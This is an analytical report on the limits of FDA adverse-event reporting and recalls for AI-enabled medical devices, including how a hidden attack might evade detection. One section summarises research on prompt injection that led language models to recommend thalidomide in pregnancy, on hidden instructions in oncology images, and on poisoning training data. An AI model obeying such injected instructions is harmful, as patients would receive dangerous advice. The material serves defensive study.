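Counts of MAUDE reports about AI-enabled devices differ by source. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 489, about half as many as Babic and colleagues. Mitra and colleagues found over 1,460. The Reuters investigation found at least 1,401, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

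| Source | Devices | Period | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 cleared by July 2023 | Up to November 2024 | 489, on 36 devices |
| Babic and colleagues | 823 authorised 2010–2023 | 2010–2023 | 943 |
| Tuoi Tre News (Reuters) | 1,357 on FDA's AI list | 2021 to October 2025 | At least 1,401 |
| Mitra and colleagues | Machine-learning devices | 2015–2024 | Over 1,460 |

The spread comes partly from differences in dates, device lists and methods of matching reports to devices. FDA's list has grown quickly, and the agency says it is not comprehensive. Lin and colleagues matched reports to devices by FDA clearance and approval numbers, which misses any report that omits the number. The 2026 cohort study searched by manufacturer and product names, which finds more reports but may also include some about older versions of a product that had no AI.

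Researchers also disagree about what counts as an AI device. Some blood glucose monitors, for example, only send readings to a separate program that uses machine learning, and excluding them removes a large number of reports. Because a few products generate most of the reports, one such decision can change the total by hundreds.

The choice of products also affects what seems to go wrong. In Mitra and colleagues' data, about 92% of events were malfunctions and 7.8% were injuries. The most common problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports. The next largest group was 295 reports with no problem listed. Another 103 reports were of false negatives, and 42 were coded as a computer software problem. A few reports describe a mistake by the AI itself. In one from 2024, a heart monitor's algorithm dismissed an episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, as false.

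Mitra and colleagues focus mainly on attackers who feed false data to a device. They cite an earlier analysis of FDA reports in which over 80% of the events involved trouble acquiring data, but the details of that analysis support their concern much less than this figure suggests. It covered 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021, 184 of which concerned a single model of mammography machine. In 203 of the reports the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical faults such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. Only 15 involved data containing errors, and 25 involved an algorithm error. Errors in how people used the devices made up just 7% of the events, but these were about four times as likely to harm a patient.

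The typical report on an "AI-enabled device" is about the machine rather than the AI inside it. These reports help keep the machines safe, but they are much less useful for estimating how often the models are wrong. The total number of reports could easily rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What recalls add

Recalls are a second source of evidence, since a company may find a fault and act on it before anyone files an adverse-event report. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked the 950 AI-enabled devices on FDA's list against the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%).

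| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recall events | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Diagnostic and measurement errors are much more prominent than mechanical problems in the recalls, which suggests that recalls may be a better place than adverse-event reports to look for incorrect software outputs. However, diagnostic and measurement errors are a broad category that includes contaminated test kits as well as faulty algorithms.

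About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices that reach the market by the same main route, known as 510(k). This route requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and usually doesn't require a new trial in patients. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

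A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Part of the reason may be that Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, so a single fault that affected several products was counted several times. The count of 60 devices is therefore more reliable than the count of 182 events.

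Other counts are lower but similar. Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls of 40 of the 691 devices they studied, including 27 recalls of one product. They attributed 75% of the recalls to software. Their examples include scans that came out flipped, a program that could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared images, and a glucose app that logged the same reading twice. The glucose app recall appears to be one that Mitra and colleagues also report, which covered 126,271 copies of Dario's Android app. None of the recall examples that Lin and colleagues give describes a security flaw.

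The 2026 cohort study *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found recalls for 43 of its 903 devices. For 22 of the 43, it found no match in either MAUDE or the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. In MAUDE, 29 had no matching report. Lin and colleagues' data, matched by a different method, give almost the same result: 26 of their 40 recalled devices had no linked adverse event.

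About two-thirds of recalled AI devices have no visible report in the database that is supposed to give early warning. Some reports probably exist but were missed in the matching. Manufacturers probably also often find faults through their own testing or through complaints that never become public reports. This is good for device safety, but less encouraging for outsiders who hope to find problems independently.

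Devices with adverse-event reports were recalled far more often than devices without them (39% versus 4% in Lin and colleagues' data). This does not establish that the reports gave early warning of recalls, because neither study appears to have checked which came first. A recall could itself prompt customers to report problems, and widely used products will also tend to have more reports and more recalls.

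The cohort study tried to identify which devices are most at risk of recall. Products that combine hardware and software had a recall hazard about 4.5 times that of software alone, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, under the model) of 1.9 to 10.7. Problems with how people used the device were associated with a hazard 3.3 times as high, and reports containing "insufficient information" with a hazard 3.1 times as high. Both of those intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, and run from just below it to more than 10. Still, the result for "insufficient information" suggests that a regulator shouldn't discard a report merely because it doesn't explain the problem.

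Both this cohort study and Lee and colleagues link recalls to limited clinical evidence. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. In the cohort study, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other factors, however, the only result the study highlights on this point is for devices missing this information, whose hazard was 1.4 times as high (interval 0.84 to 3.52). The link is plausible, but the adjusted evidence from 2026 is weak.

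Lee and colleagues also could not include software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls. This gap is important for AI because if a company notices that its model performs badly and replaces it in a routine update, the event may never appear in the recall counts.

### Injuries without a rate

The most serious recent allegations concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. According to Tuoi Tre News, FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before that. Since then, FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after the system showed surgeons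 the wrong position for their instruments. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued, and one alleges that the product was safer before the company added AI. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the injuries to the system or its AI. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

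The reports cannot settle this dispute, because nobody outside the company knows how many operations used TruDi in each period. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = number of uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone reports

Only the number of reports is public. For TruDi, it rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly ninefold. The AI could have made failures nine times as common, or surgeons could have used the system nine times as often with no change in its safety. Use could also have tripled while publicity and lawsuits tripled the share of failures that people reported. The before-and-after comparison justifies an investigation, but it isn't enough to conclude that AI caused the injuries.

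Products also can't be compared without knowing how many times each was used (the denominator). Babic and colleagues point out that the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports. Both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill a patient if it happened again. Dario's monitor had 275 reports, many of which described user mistakes, such as testing with expired strips. Ranking the two by number of reports would be misleading about which one deserves attention.

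FDA can ask manufacturers for more information, but it has lost some of the people best able to interpret it. Former and current employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one unit left after cuts in early 2025. Their work included testing whether devices' performance deteriorated over time.

### Failures that no single report can show

Better forms and prompt reporting would still leave out some of the most characteristic failures of AI. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that tells a doctor there is an 80% chance that a patient has a certain disease. If the patient turns out not to have it, that doesn't show that the program malfunctioned, because one in five such patients will be healthy even if the program is working perfectly.

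The fault becomes visible only across many patients. Suppose the program gives the same 80% figure to 100 people and only 30 of them have the disease. If its estimates were correct, about 80 would have it, and chance would rarely move the total by more than about eight. A result of 30 is overwhelming evidence that the program is badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often the disease occurs. Yet none of the doctors treating the 70 healthy patients would have had a clear malfunction to report.

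The paper describes three properties that have the same difficulty:

- **Concept drift** is a change in the relationship between a program's inputs and the correct answer. A tool that learned to rank patients for admission to a general ward may go wrong in intensive care, where the same symptoms imply different risks.
- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs alone. A model might learn from obese younger men and then serve older men who are not obese, although diabetes is equally common in both groups.
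- **Algorithmic stability** means that similar patients get similar results. In mathematical terms, the difference between two outputs should be no more than a fixed multiple of the difference between the two inputs.

Stability matters most for security because an attacker who slightly alters a scan can completely change the model's answer only if the model is unstable. Detecting instability requires comparing results from at least two similar patients, or from the same scan before and after a small alteration. An adverse-event form has no place for such a comparison.

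Some failures do not appear even in a hospital's own records of harm. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage program so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Because nobody is injured and poor usefulness is not normally reportable, the manufacturer and the FDA may never learn that the product doesn't work.

### Proposals for regular performance reports

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers of AI devices should report on a schedule as well as after an adverse event. Every three months, a company would tell FDA if it had significantly updated its training data or if the conditions in which customers used the device had substantially changed. It would also report the device's performance, including results for different patient groups. FDA would first consult companies on which measures to use and publish them as draft guidance.

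To test stability, manufacturers would compare pairs of similar patients and search for adversarial attacks that fool the model. This part of the proposal is the most relevant to security because it could uncover weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Its value would depend on how hard manufacturers tried to break their own products and whether FDA could check their work.

Periodic reports would be good at detecting the badly calibrated program, since they look at many patients together. They could also supply the missing denominator if FDA required companies to state how often customers had used the device, which goes beyond the proposal. They would be much less likely to reveal an attack on a few people. If a program normally misreads 500 of 10,000 scans in a quarter, five more errors caused by an attacker would not stand out. A manufacturer can also report only the changes it knows about,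 and the proposal acknowledges that a hospital's patients may change without the company noticing.

The paper also recommends tighter quality control of ordinary reports, which should help with blank fields and inconsistent categories. A more doubtful suggestion is that independent investigators should examine serious injuries and deaths before companies file their reports. This would reduce over-attribution, but it could further delay reports, many of which are already months late. It might also filter out events with no obvious cause, including attacks. An independent investigation after filing would keep the early warning and still correct the record.

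As a bigger change, the authors favour labels like those on packaged food, which would tell users what a model does and which patients its developers tested it on. If the label showed that the tests had covered only white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a doctor would have reason to be careful about using the model on a young Black woman in California. Such a label may prevent some misuse, but it can't detect a failure once the product is in use.

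BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial in which researchers argue for active surveillance using data from routine health care. MAUDE would then supplement that system. Active surveillance would not depend on a nurse suspecting a device, and it could count unharmed patients as well as harmed ones. For AI, it would work only if health records showed which program and version had handled each case.

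## An attack on an AI device, followed through the reporting system

Late, incomplete and missing reports make ordinary failures hard to find. An attack could be even harder to find through the same system, because the attacker may have designed it to look like an ordinary failure. Following a hypothetical attack from a patient's home to FDA's database shows where the evidence could disappear.

Suppose a man with diabetes wears a sensor that measures his glucose every five minutes. The sensor sends each reading to an app on his phone, which passes it to an AI model on a remote server. The model calculates an insulin dose, which appears on his screen or goes straight to an insulin pump. One night an attacker raises the readings before they reach the model, which then recommends insulin he doesn't need. His glucose drops, and his wife finds him sweating and confused and calls an ambulance.

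Mitra and colleagues also use glucose systems as their main example. Patients rely on these systems at home without constant medical supervision, and one system can combine products from several companies.

The man's injury is reportable whether or not anyone knows about the attacker. But FDA can learn of the attack only if someone notices that the dose was wrong, blames the device, reports the event, and records enough detail for an analyst to suspect tampering.

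### What an attacker can change

The attack on the glucose system alters the model's inputs but not the model itself, which calculates a reasonable dose for the readings it receives. An emergency doctor would see a diabetes patient with low blood sugar, which is common, and might suspect a faulty sensor, a skipped meal or an insulin error.

Altered inputs may be even harder to spot in medical images. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), the alteration that most degraded an AI classifier's performance also best preserved the look of the original X-ray. A radiologist could read such an image correctly and assume that the AI had made a mistake. An attacker can also hide instructions in the text or images that a language model processes, which is known as prompt injection. The resulting advice is fluent and fits the patient's symptoms, so it looks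 much like the model's normal advice.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips misleading examples into a model's training data. The model then keeps making the same kind of mistake without further interference. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, drew on 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a model, even when the dataset is very large. They imagine an insider who adds about 250 altered images to a training set of a million (0.025%), causing the model to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Doctors might notice the pattern but attribute it to the kind of bias they already expect from medical AI.

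Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning would commonly go undetected for six to twelve months, and sometimes for years. These estimates are judgments about invented scenarios, and there is no documented incident to check them against. The risk of poisoning may also recur after sale if the manufacturer retrains the model, for example under a predetermined change control plan.

An attacker can also tamper with the software by changing the program, its settings or the stored model. Crude tampering might freeze the screen, which staff would notice at once and probably treat as a fault, but subtler changes might only make the device's answers worse. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) says that stolen login details lead to a data breach when used on a hospital's ordinary computers, but could lead to poorer clinical advice when used on the platform that runs a diagnostic model,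 with no obvious system event for the security team to investigate.

### What researchers have shown in the laboratory

Mitra and colleagues judged 11 of 15 AI devices to be open to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds a model false readings or images. They identified the type of model in each device, looked for published attacks on that type, and searched for known weaknesses in the cameras, meters, phones and networks that could connect to the device. Because manufacturers often keep their models secret, the researchers had to guess the type for about half of the devices. They did not attack any of the devices, so the 11 are plausible targets, but nobody has shown that an attack on each would succeed.

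Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, came closer to a real attack on a glucose system. They could not obtain the algorithm of the commercial app they wanted to study, so they used a published prediction model and records from six people with type 1 diabetes. Their simulated attacker could change the sensor readings but knew nothing about how the model worked internally. Without false readings, the model's typical error was about 18 mg/dL. With them, the model classed normal or low glucose as high, in some cases every time.

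This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the false readings were all in the high range and any sensible model would predict high glucose from them. The simulation also assumed that the attacker already had access to the readings, which may be the hard part. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals have known critical vulnerabilities. They also found that for over 65% of AI devices, the public summaries submitted to FDA either didn't explain how the manufacturer had assessed security risks or described an inadequate method. Access is probably not a great obstacle for a determined attacker, though a critical flaw doesn't always let someone change a device's data.

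The evidence on language models is more direct, because researchers attacked commercial products. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The models made unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 conversations with hidden instructions and in 4 of 108 without them. The team then tested three leading models of October 2025 using the case of a pregnant patient with nausea. Two recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all five attempts, and the third did so in four of five. Newer models have since replaced all three and may be more resistant.

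*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* reports similar weaknesses in models that interpret images. The researchers hid instructions in medical images in ways that were not obvious to people, and all four models were susceptible across 594 attacks. These were general-purpose models rather than authorised medical devices, so a harmful answer from one might never lead to a device report.

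All of this evidence comes from laboratories. It makes attacks on medical AI plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone has harmed a patient with one.

### Who would notice?

Elnawawy and colleagues explain why even a doctor could miss a wrong output. Normal measurements vary widely between patients with the same condition. Doctors use some AI devices only in emergencies or for rare procedures, and may then have no earlier results from the patient to compare with. Patients at home are even less likely to recognise a mistake.

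People also tend to accept a computer's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. These results call for some caution because the AI was simulated and its suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 cases in the main part of the experiment, a high error rate for a product that doctors would keep using. Still, the experiment suggests that an attacker who corrupts an AI's advice may also mislead the person who is supposed to check it.

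Radiologists do better at spotting fake images when they know to look for them. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of 17 radiologists on real and AI-generated X-rays. When they did not know the study's purpose, only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Once the researchers told them that some images were synthetic, their average accuracy was 75%, and years of experience made no difference.

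These images were entirely synthetic, and an attacker may evade detection more often by starting from a real one. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* found that radiologists detected fakes less often when software had built them from a real, normal X-ray. But when the radiologists could compare images in pairs, they identified most of the fakes they had missed. This suggests that hospitals could make altered scans easier to detect by keeping a protected copy of each original.

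Warning people about possible tampering may not be enough for them to detect it in written records. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026), participants knew that someone might have used AI to alter some of the doctors' notes they were reviewing. They caught only 125 of the 348 altered notes (36%), and more than half of the notes they flagged were genuine.

The experiment most similar to the glucose attack involved patient monitors without AI. In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021), 20 intensive care nurses worked on a mock ward in Germany, each looking after three patients played by actors. The nurses thought the study was about improving workflows. One after another, the patients' monitors displayed dangerously low blood pressure, although the patients showed no sign of it.

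None of the nurses rejected the readings while the alarms came from individual patients' monitors. When all six monitors on the ward sounded an alarm together, 12 nurses stopped trusting them, 11 of whom had received hints from a colleague who knew about the experiment. The other eight never clearly rejected the readings, and four of them continued treatment that could have harmed real patients.

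Ten of the nurses who rejected the readings planned to call technical support, which Willing and colleagues considered the ideal response. Only one said that somebody might be manipulating the data. The study was small and all the nurses came from one hospital, but it is better evidence than most on how staff would react without a warning.

### Blaming the right thing

Suppose the man's doctor does suspect the equipment. His sensor, phone, app and pump may come from four different companies. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAMD* that patients or healthcare providers with no security expertise often connect the parts of an AI system themselves after buying them. This makes attacks hard for manufacturers to foresee, and would also make them hard to investigate.

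The sensor's manufacturer could test it and find it accurate, because the attacker changed the readings after they left the sensor. The app's manufacturer could find that its model gave a suitable dose for the readings it received. The pump's manufacturer could confirm that the pump delivered the dose requested. Each manufacturer could honestly conclude that its own product had worked, and might not see the other two investigations.

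This is an example of the attribution problem. Investigators can't tell from a wrong output alone whether it came from a worn part, a user's mistake, a weak model or an attacker. In the adverse-event reports that Mitra and colleagues examined, about 61% of the reported problems concerned poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negatives. Most of these probably had ordinary causes. But an attack on a model's inputs would produce the same kinds of problem, so a report of one would fall into the largest group in the data.

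The best evidence of tampering would be a mismatch between the reading stored on the sensor and the reading that reached the model. A blood test from the same time would show which reading was right. An analyst would also want exact times, software versions and a record of network activity. Someone would have to save all this before the man throws away the sensor, and the staff treating him would have little reason to think of it.

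Comparing his case with others could also help, but Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws can make this harder by restricting how hospitals link and audit patients' records.

### The chance of one usable report

A simple formula combines the steps. Let *a* be the chance that someone notices the error. Then *b* is the chance that they blame the device, *c* the chance that they report it, and *d* the chance that the report contains enough to suspect an attack, in each case assuming that the earlier steps have happened. For one patient, the chance of a usable report is *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*, or *abcd*. If the attack affects *n* patients, the chance of at least one usable report is:

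1 − (1 − *abcd*)^*n*

Nobody has measured these probabilities for attacks on AI devices, so the values below are invented. For comparison, the second row describes a visible defect, such as a cracked sensor. Its *d* is 1 because almost any report of a crack reveals the defect.

| Event | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Chance with 20 patients | Chance with 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attack | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 59% |
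| Visible defect | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 63% | Almost 100% |

With these values, a usable report becomes more likely than not only after the attack has affected about 770 patients, compared with about 15 for the defect.

Because the formula multiplies the steps, a tenfold improvement in any step has the same effect. If every report on an attack contained enough technical detail (*d* = 1), the chance of detecting an attack affecting 20 patients would rise from 2% to 17%. Most small attacks would still go undetected because few patients' cases would lead to a report.

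The formula also assumes that patients' cases are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose one manufacturer investigates all the complaints, and there is only a 10% chance that its staff ever consider tampering. The chance of detection then can't exceed 10%, however many patients the attacker harms, whereas the formula gives 59% for 1,000 patients. This kind of dependence seems likely, so the figures for large attacks are probably too high.

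Dependence can also help, because a manufacturer that has recognised one attack can look through old complaints for others. The formula doesn't account for this, for how long the report takes to arrive, or for whether anybody at FDA reads it closely.

### Two reports among two hundred

An analyst might also detect an attack statistically, even if no report mentions tampering. Device reports can't show how common an event is (FDA, *Device Adverse Event Overview*), but analysts can compare the mix of problems reported for different products. Lagakos and DuMouchel (2006), in *Safe Medical Devices for Children*, review methods for doing this that need only counts of events, not the number of times people used a device. In a paper on data mining, FDA describes using these methods on its larger safety databases.

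A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. It divides the share of a product's reports that describe a certain problem by the share of other products' reports that describe the same problem:

ratio = (reports of the problem ÷ all reports, for this device) ÷ (reports of the problem ÷ all reports, for other devices)

Suppose the glucose app has 200 reports, of which 30 are coded "incorrect result". Similar products have 20,000 reports, of which 3,000 have the same code. Both shares are 15%, so their ratio is 1.00 and the app looks normal. If two more reports come in from patients whom the attacker harmed, both with that code, the app's share becomes 32 out of 202, or 15.8%, and the ratio rises to only 1.06.

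A ratio of 1.06 would not prompt an investigation. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, gives the usual thresholds for a drug safety signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. For the glucose app, the ratio would not reach 2 until 43 attack reports had arrived. With the invented probabilities above, only 0.9% of affected patients' cases would lead to a report (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1), so about 4,800 patients would have to be affected to produce 43 reports.

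The attack reports are hard to pick out because "incorrect result" is such a common complaint. A rare code would make them much easier to detect. Suppose a code for security problems appears in 2 of the 20,000 comparison reports and has never appeared for this app. Three attack reports with that code would give a ratio of almost 150. But reporters would choose the security code only if they already suspected an attack, so the statistics work well mainly after someone has done the hardest part, which is to suspect one.

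### The attacker's choice of target and timing

An attacker can choose which patients to target and when, whereas a worn part fails regardless of who is using the device or who is watching. If the patients' illness already explains a bad outcome, as with people who often have low blood sugar, the error is less likely to be noticed or blamed on the device. Willing and colleagues set their simulation during a night shift because attackers may wait for a night or weekend, when fewer staff are available to detect the problem.

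If the attacks are months apart, the resulting complaints are hard to distinguish from routine ones. If the attacks stop, an investigator who tests the device later will find it working properly, whereas a worn sensor would probably fail the same test.

Comparing an app with its competitors can miss an attack on a component they share. Incorrect results may become more common in all of them, so the proportional reporting ratio could stay close to 1 while the total number of injuries rises.

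An attack that caused several incorrect results on the same day would be much easier to detect. Suppose the glucose app's 30 reports of incorrect results are spread over a year, or about one every twelve days. If the events occur at random, the chance of five on any given day is about one in 34 million. Five reports with the same event date would therefore be a strong reason to investigate, although many reports on AI devices have no event date.

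Similar failures at many sites also help, because they make a local cause, such as one badly trained nurse, less likely. On a smaller scale, in the mock ward in Germany, an alarm from one monitor suggested a sick patient, but alarms from all six persuaded most of the nurses that the monitors were wrong. This only helps if someone can see all the sites at once, as the nurses could at their central monitoring station.

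The other main advantage is that the harm is visible. People are more likely to question the device when a man loses consciousness soon after an automatic dose of insulin than when a cancer diagnosis comes a year late. Attackers who want a ransom or publicity usually have to reveal themselves. The reporting system is weakest against someone who wants to hurt a few people without being noticed.

### Injuries that nobody called cyber

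In Control Global's *Medical device control system cyber incidents have injured and killed people* (2026), the security specialist Joe Weiss lists several harmful incidents that he says investigators never identified as cyber-related. The largest involves Abbott glucose sensors that gave falsely low readings. By 14 November 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths. Weiss also includes an insulin pump app that kept crashing and draining the pump's battery, with 224 injuries, and the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose programming errors led to massive overdoses in the 1980s.

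The title is accurate only under Weiss's broad definition of a cyber incident, which includes unintentional failures of electronic communication. All his examples are faults in software, design or calibration. None involves an attacker, so they don't show that attacks have injured patients.

Weiss usefully points out that a hospital or company won't start its response to a cyber incident if nobody identifies the event as one. The Abbott case shows that false glucose readings can do serious harm. An attacker who produced similar readings in a few patients might cause injuries that look just like those from a faulty sensor.

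The formula for usable reports gives a rough idea of how reassuring it is that no attacks are known. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden attack on 1,000 patients has occurred, then searches the reports thoroughly and finds nothing usable. With the invented values, that chance should fall to about 29%. For an attack on 20 patients, it should fall only to 49.5%. FDA's statement that it knows of no injury or death from a cybersecurity incident is therefore moderately reassuring about large attacks but provides almost no evidence against small ones.

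## FDA's separate rules for security vulnerabilities

Adverse-event reporting works only if somebody notices that a device has gone wrong. FDA also has a second approach, which looks for weaknesses that attackers may not have exploited yet. Its *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers search for vulnerabilities in products already on sale, judge how dangerous each one is, and fix the dangerous ones before an attacker finds them. The guidance covers any marketed device that contains software, including old models still in use, so it applies to AI-enabled devices, although none of its worked examples involves AI.

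Most of the document is advice, and manufacturers can use another method if it satisfies the law. But the document also explains when FDA will not enforce Part 806, the binding rule on reporting corrections and removals, so companies have a practical reason to follow the advice.

The process begins with a cybersecurity signal, FDA's term for any information pointing to a possible or confirmed vulnerability or attack that could affect a device. A signal does not have to involve a patient. It may come from a customer's complaint, the company's own tests, a security researcher, a government response team, or another industry, such as banking, that uses the same software. FDA also recommends coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a company sets up a procedure for outsiders to report flaws and acknowledges each report.

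### Rating a vulnerability

The manufacturer first rates exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use the vulnerability. FDA suggests using a scoring system such as the public Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score depends on, among other things, whether someone could attack over a network or would need physical access to the device, how complex the attack would be, whether it requires a login or a user's help, and whether working attack code already exists.

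The manufacturer then rates how badly an attack could hurt a patient. FDA offers five levels as one possible scale:

- Negligible: inconvenience or temporary discomfort.
- Minor: a temporary injury that needs no professional treatment.
- Serious: an injury that needs professional treatment.
- Critical: permanent impairment or a life-threatening injury.
- Catastrophic: death.

The two ratings together determine whether the risk is controlled, meaning the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptably low, or uncontrolled. FDA suggests plotting exploitability against severity on a grid. It acknowledges that some cases will fall near the boundary but still wants a yes-or-no decision. Each manufacturer sets the boundary for its own products.

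Whether a vulnerability's risk counts as controlled depends on the device's protections as well as the flaw. Two of FDA's examples involve a device with an open but unused communication port. The risk is controlled in one because the device's design prevents anyone from installing unauthorised software remotely, so an attacker would need physical access. The other device has no such protection, so the risk is uncontrolled. A manufacturer can also reduce the risk with a compensating control, a safeguard outside the device's own design, such as telling hospitals to disconnect the device from their network if it can work safely offline.

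FDA counts only physical injury and death as patient harm. In another example, a faulty database setting would let an intruder read patients' records but not change them, and the manufacturer rates the risk as controlled. This is reasonable for a database, but the same reasoning could understate the danger of a stolen AI model. A thief with a private copy of a diagnostic model could test altered scans on it until one fooled it, then use that scan against a hospital. FDA advises manufacturers to consider the future impact of flaws that seem harmless now, and they could consider model theft at that point.

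### Why FDA suggests a score instead of a probability

Safety engineers normally define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. They rarely have a record of past failures from which to estimate the probability of harm from an attack. When data are missing, they usually make a reasonable worst-case estimate or set the probability to one. FDA accepts both methods but suggests scoring exploitability instead.

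Setting every probability to one hides differences between vulnerabilities. If two flaws could both kill, one that anyone on the internet could use would look no more urgent than one that requires an hour alone with the device. An exploitability score distinguishes them by how easy they are to exploit.

FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance of February 2026 states that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It gives the example of a software fault that a clinician occasionally triggers by accident. The fault may be acceptable because it is rare, but an attacker could look for it and trigger it continuously, so its past frequency is a poor predictor of how often it will be triggered deliberately. FDA also expects a known flaw to become easier to exploit as the device ages.

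A vulnerability score measures how easy an attack would be, not whether anyone wants to carry one out. A pacemaker flaw that an attacker can exploit only from nearby may get a lower score than one exploitable over the internet, yet it would be enough for someone who wanted to kill a particular patient. In its 2016 guidance, FDA tells manufacturers to think carefully about how much weight to give each factor.

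### What goes unreported

FDA considers a patch for a controlled risk an improvement to the device, not a repair. The manufacturer generally doesn't have to report the patch under Part 806, even if it goes out ahead of schedule to many units. According to FDA, most security fixes are of this kind.

A manufacturer that fixes an uncontrolled risk must normally report it. However, FDA does not intend to enforce that requirement if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

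- It knows of no death or serious adverse event associated with the vulnerability.
- Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells customers and users, identifies temporary protections and draws up a plan to fix the problem.
- Within 60 days of learning of it, it tests a fix and distributes it, bringing the risk down to an acceptable level.
- It takes an active part in an Information Sharing and Analysis Organization (ISAO), a body through which companies share threats and vulnerabilities, and gives the ISAO whatever it tells customers.

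| Situation | Report to FDA under Part 806 |
|---|---|
| Controlled risk | Generally not required |
| Uncontrolled risk, all four conditions met | Required by the regulation, but FDA does not intend to enforce it |
| Uncontrolled risk, any condition missed | Required, unless the company has already reported it under Part 803 |

To count as an active participant in an ISAO, a company must share information about vulnerabilities and have a documented process for acting on what it receives from others. Paying a membership fee is not enough. The ISAO must also have written policies on matters such as privacy. FDA recommends that companies keep evidence that they meet these criteria.

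FDA still learns about some of the otherwise unreported fixes from annual reports. Manufacturers of devices with premarket approval, the strictest route to market and the usual one for pacemakers, should describe vulnerabilities and the resulting changes in these reports. They should also state how they learned of the flaw, whether the risk was controlled, and which ISAO they informed. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route generally have no such annual report.

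### Three of FDA's examples

In the first example, a customer complains that malware has infected a blood gas analyser, which measures oxygen and other gases in a patient's blood. The customer worries that the malware may be altering the results. The manufacturer confirms the infection but finds that the malware does not change the data, which the analyser stores and transmits without encryption. The manufacturer rates the risk as controlled, tells users how to remove the infection, and plans extra protection. It does not have to report the change under Part 806.

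This outcome is sensible if the investigation was right, but FDA will probably never check the investigation. The example also helps explain why outsiders find so few infections in FDA's records. For many of the infections the Department of Veterans Affairs counted, a hospital could likewise have complained and the manufacturer cleaned up the device without a recall appearing in FDA's database.

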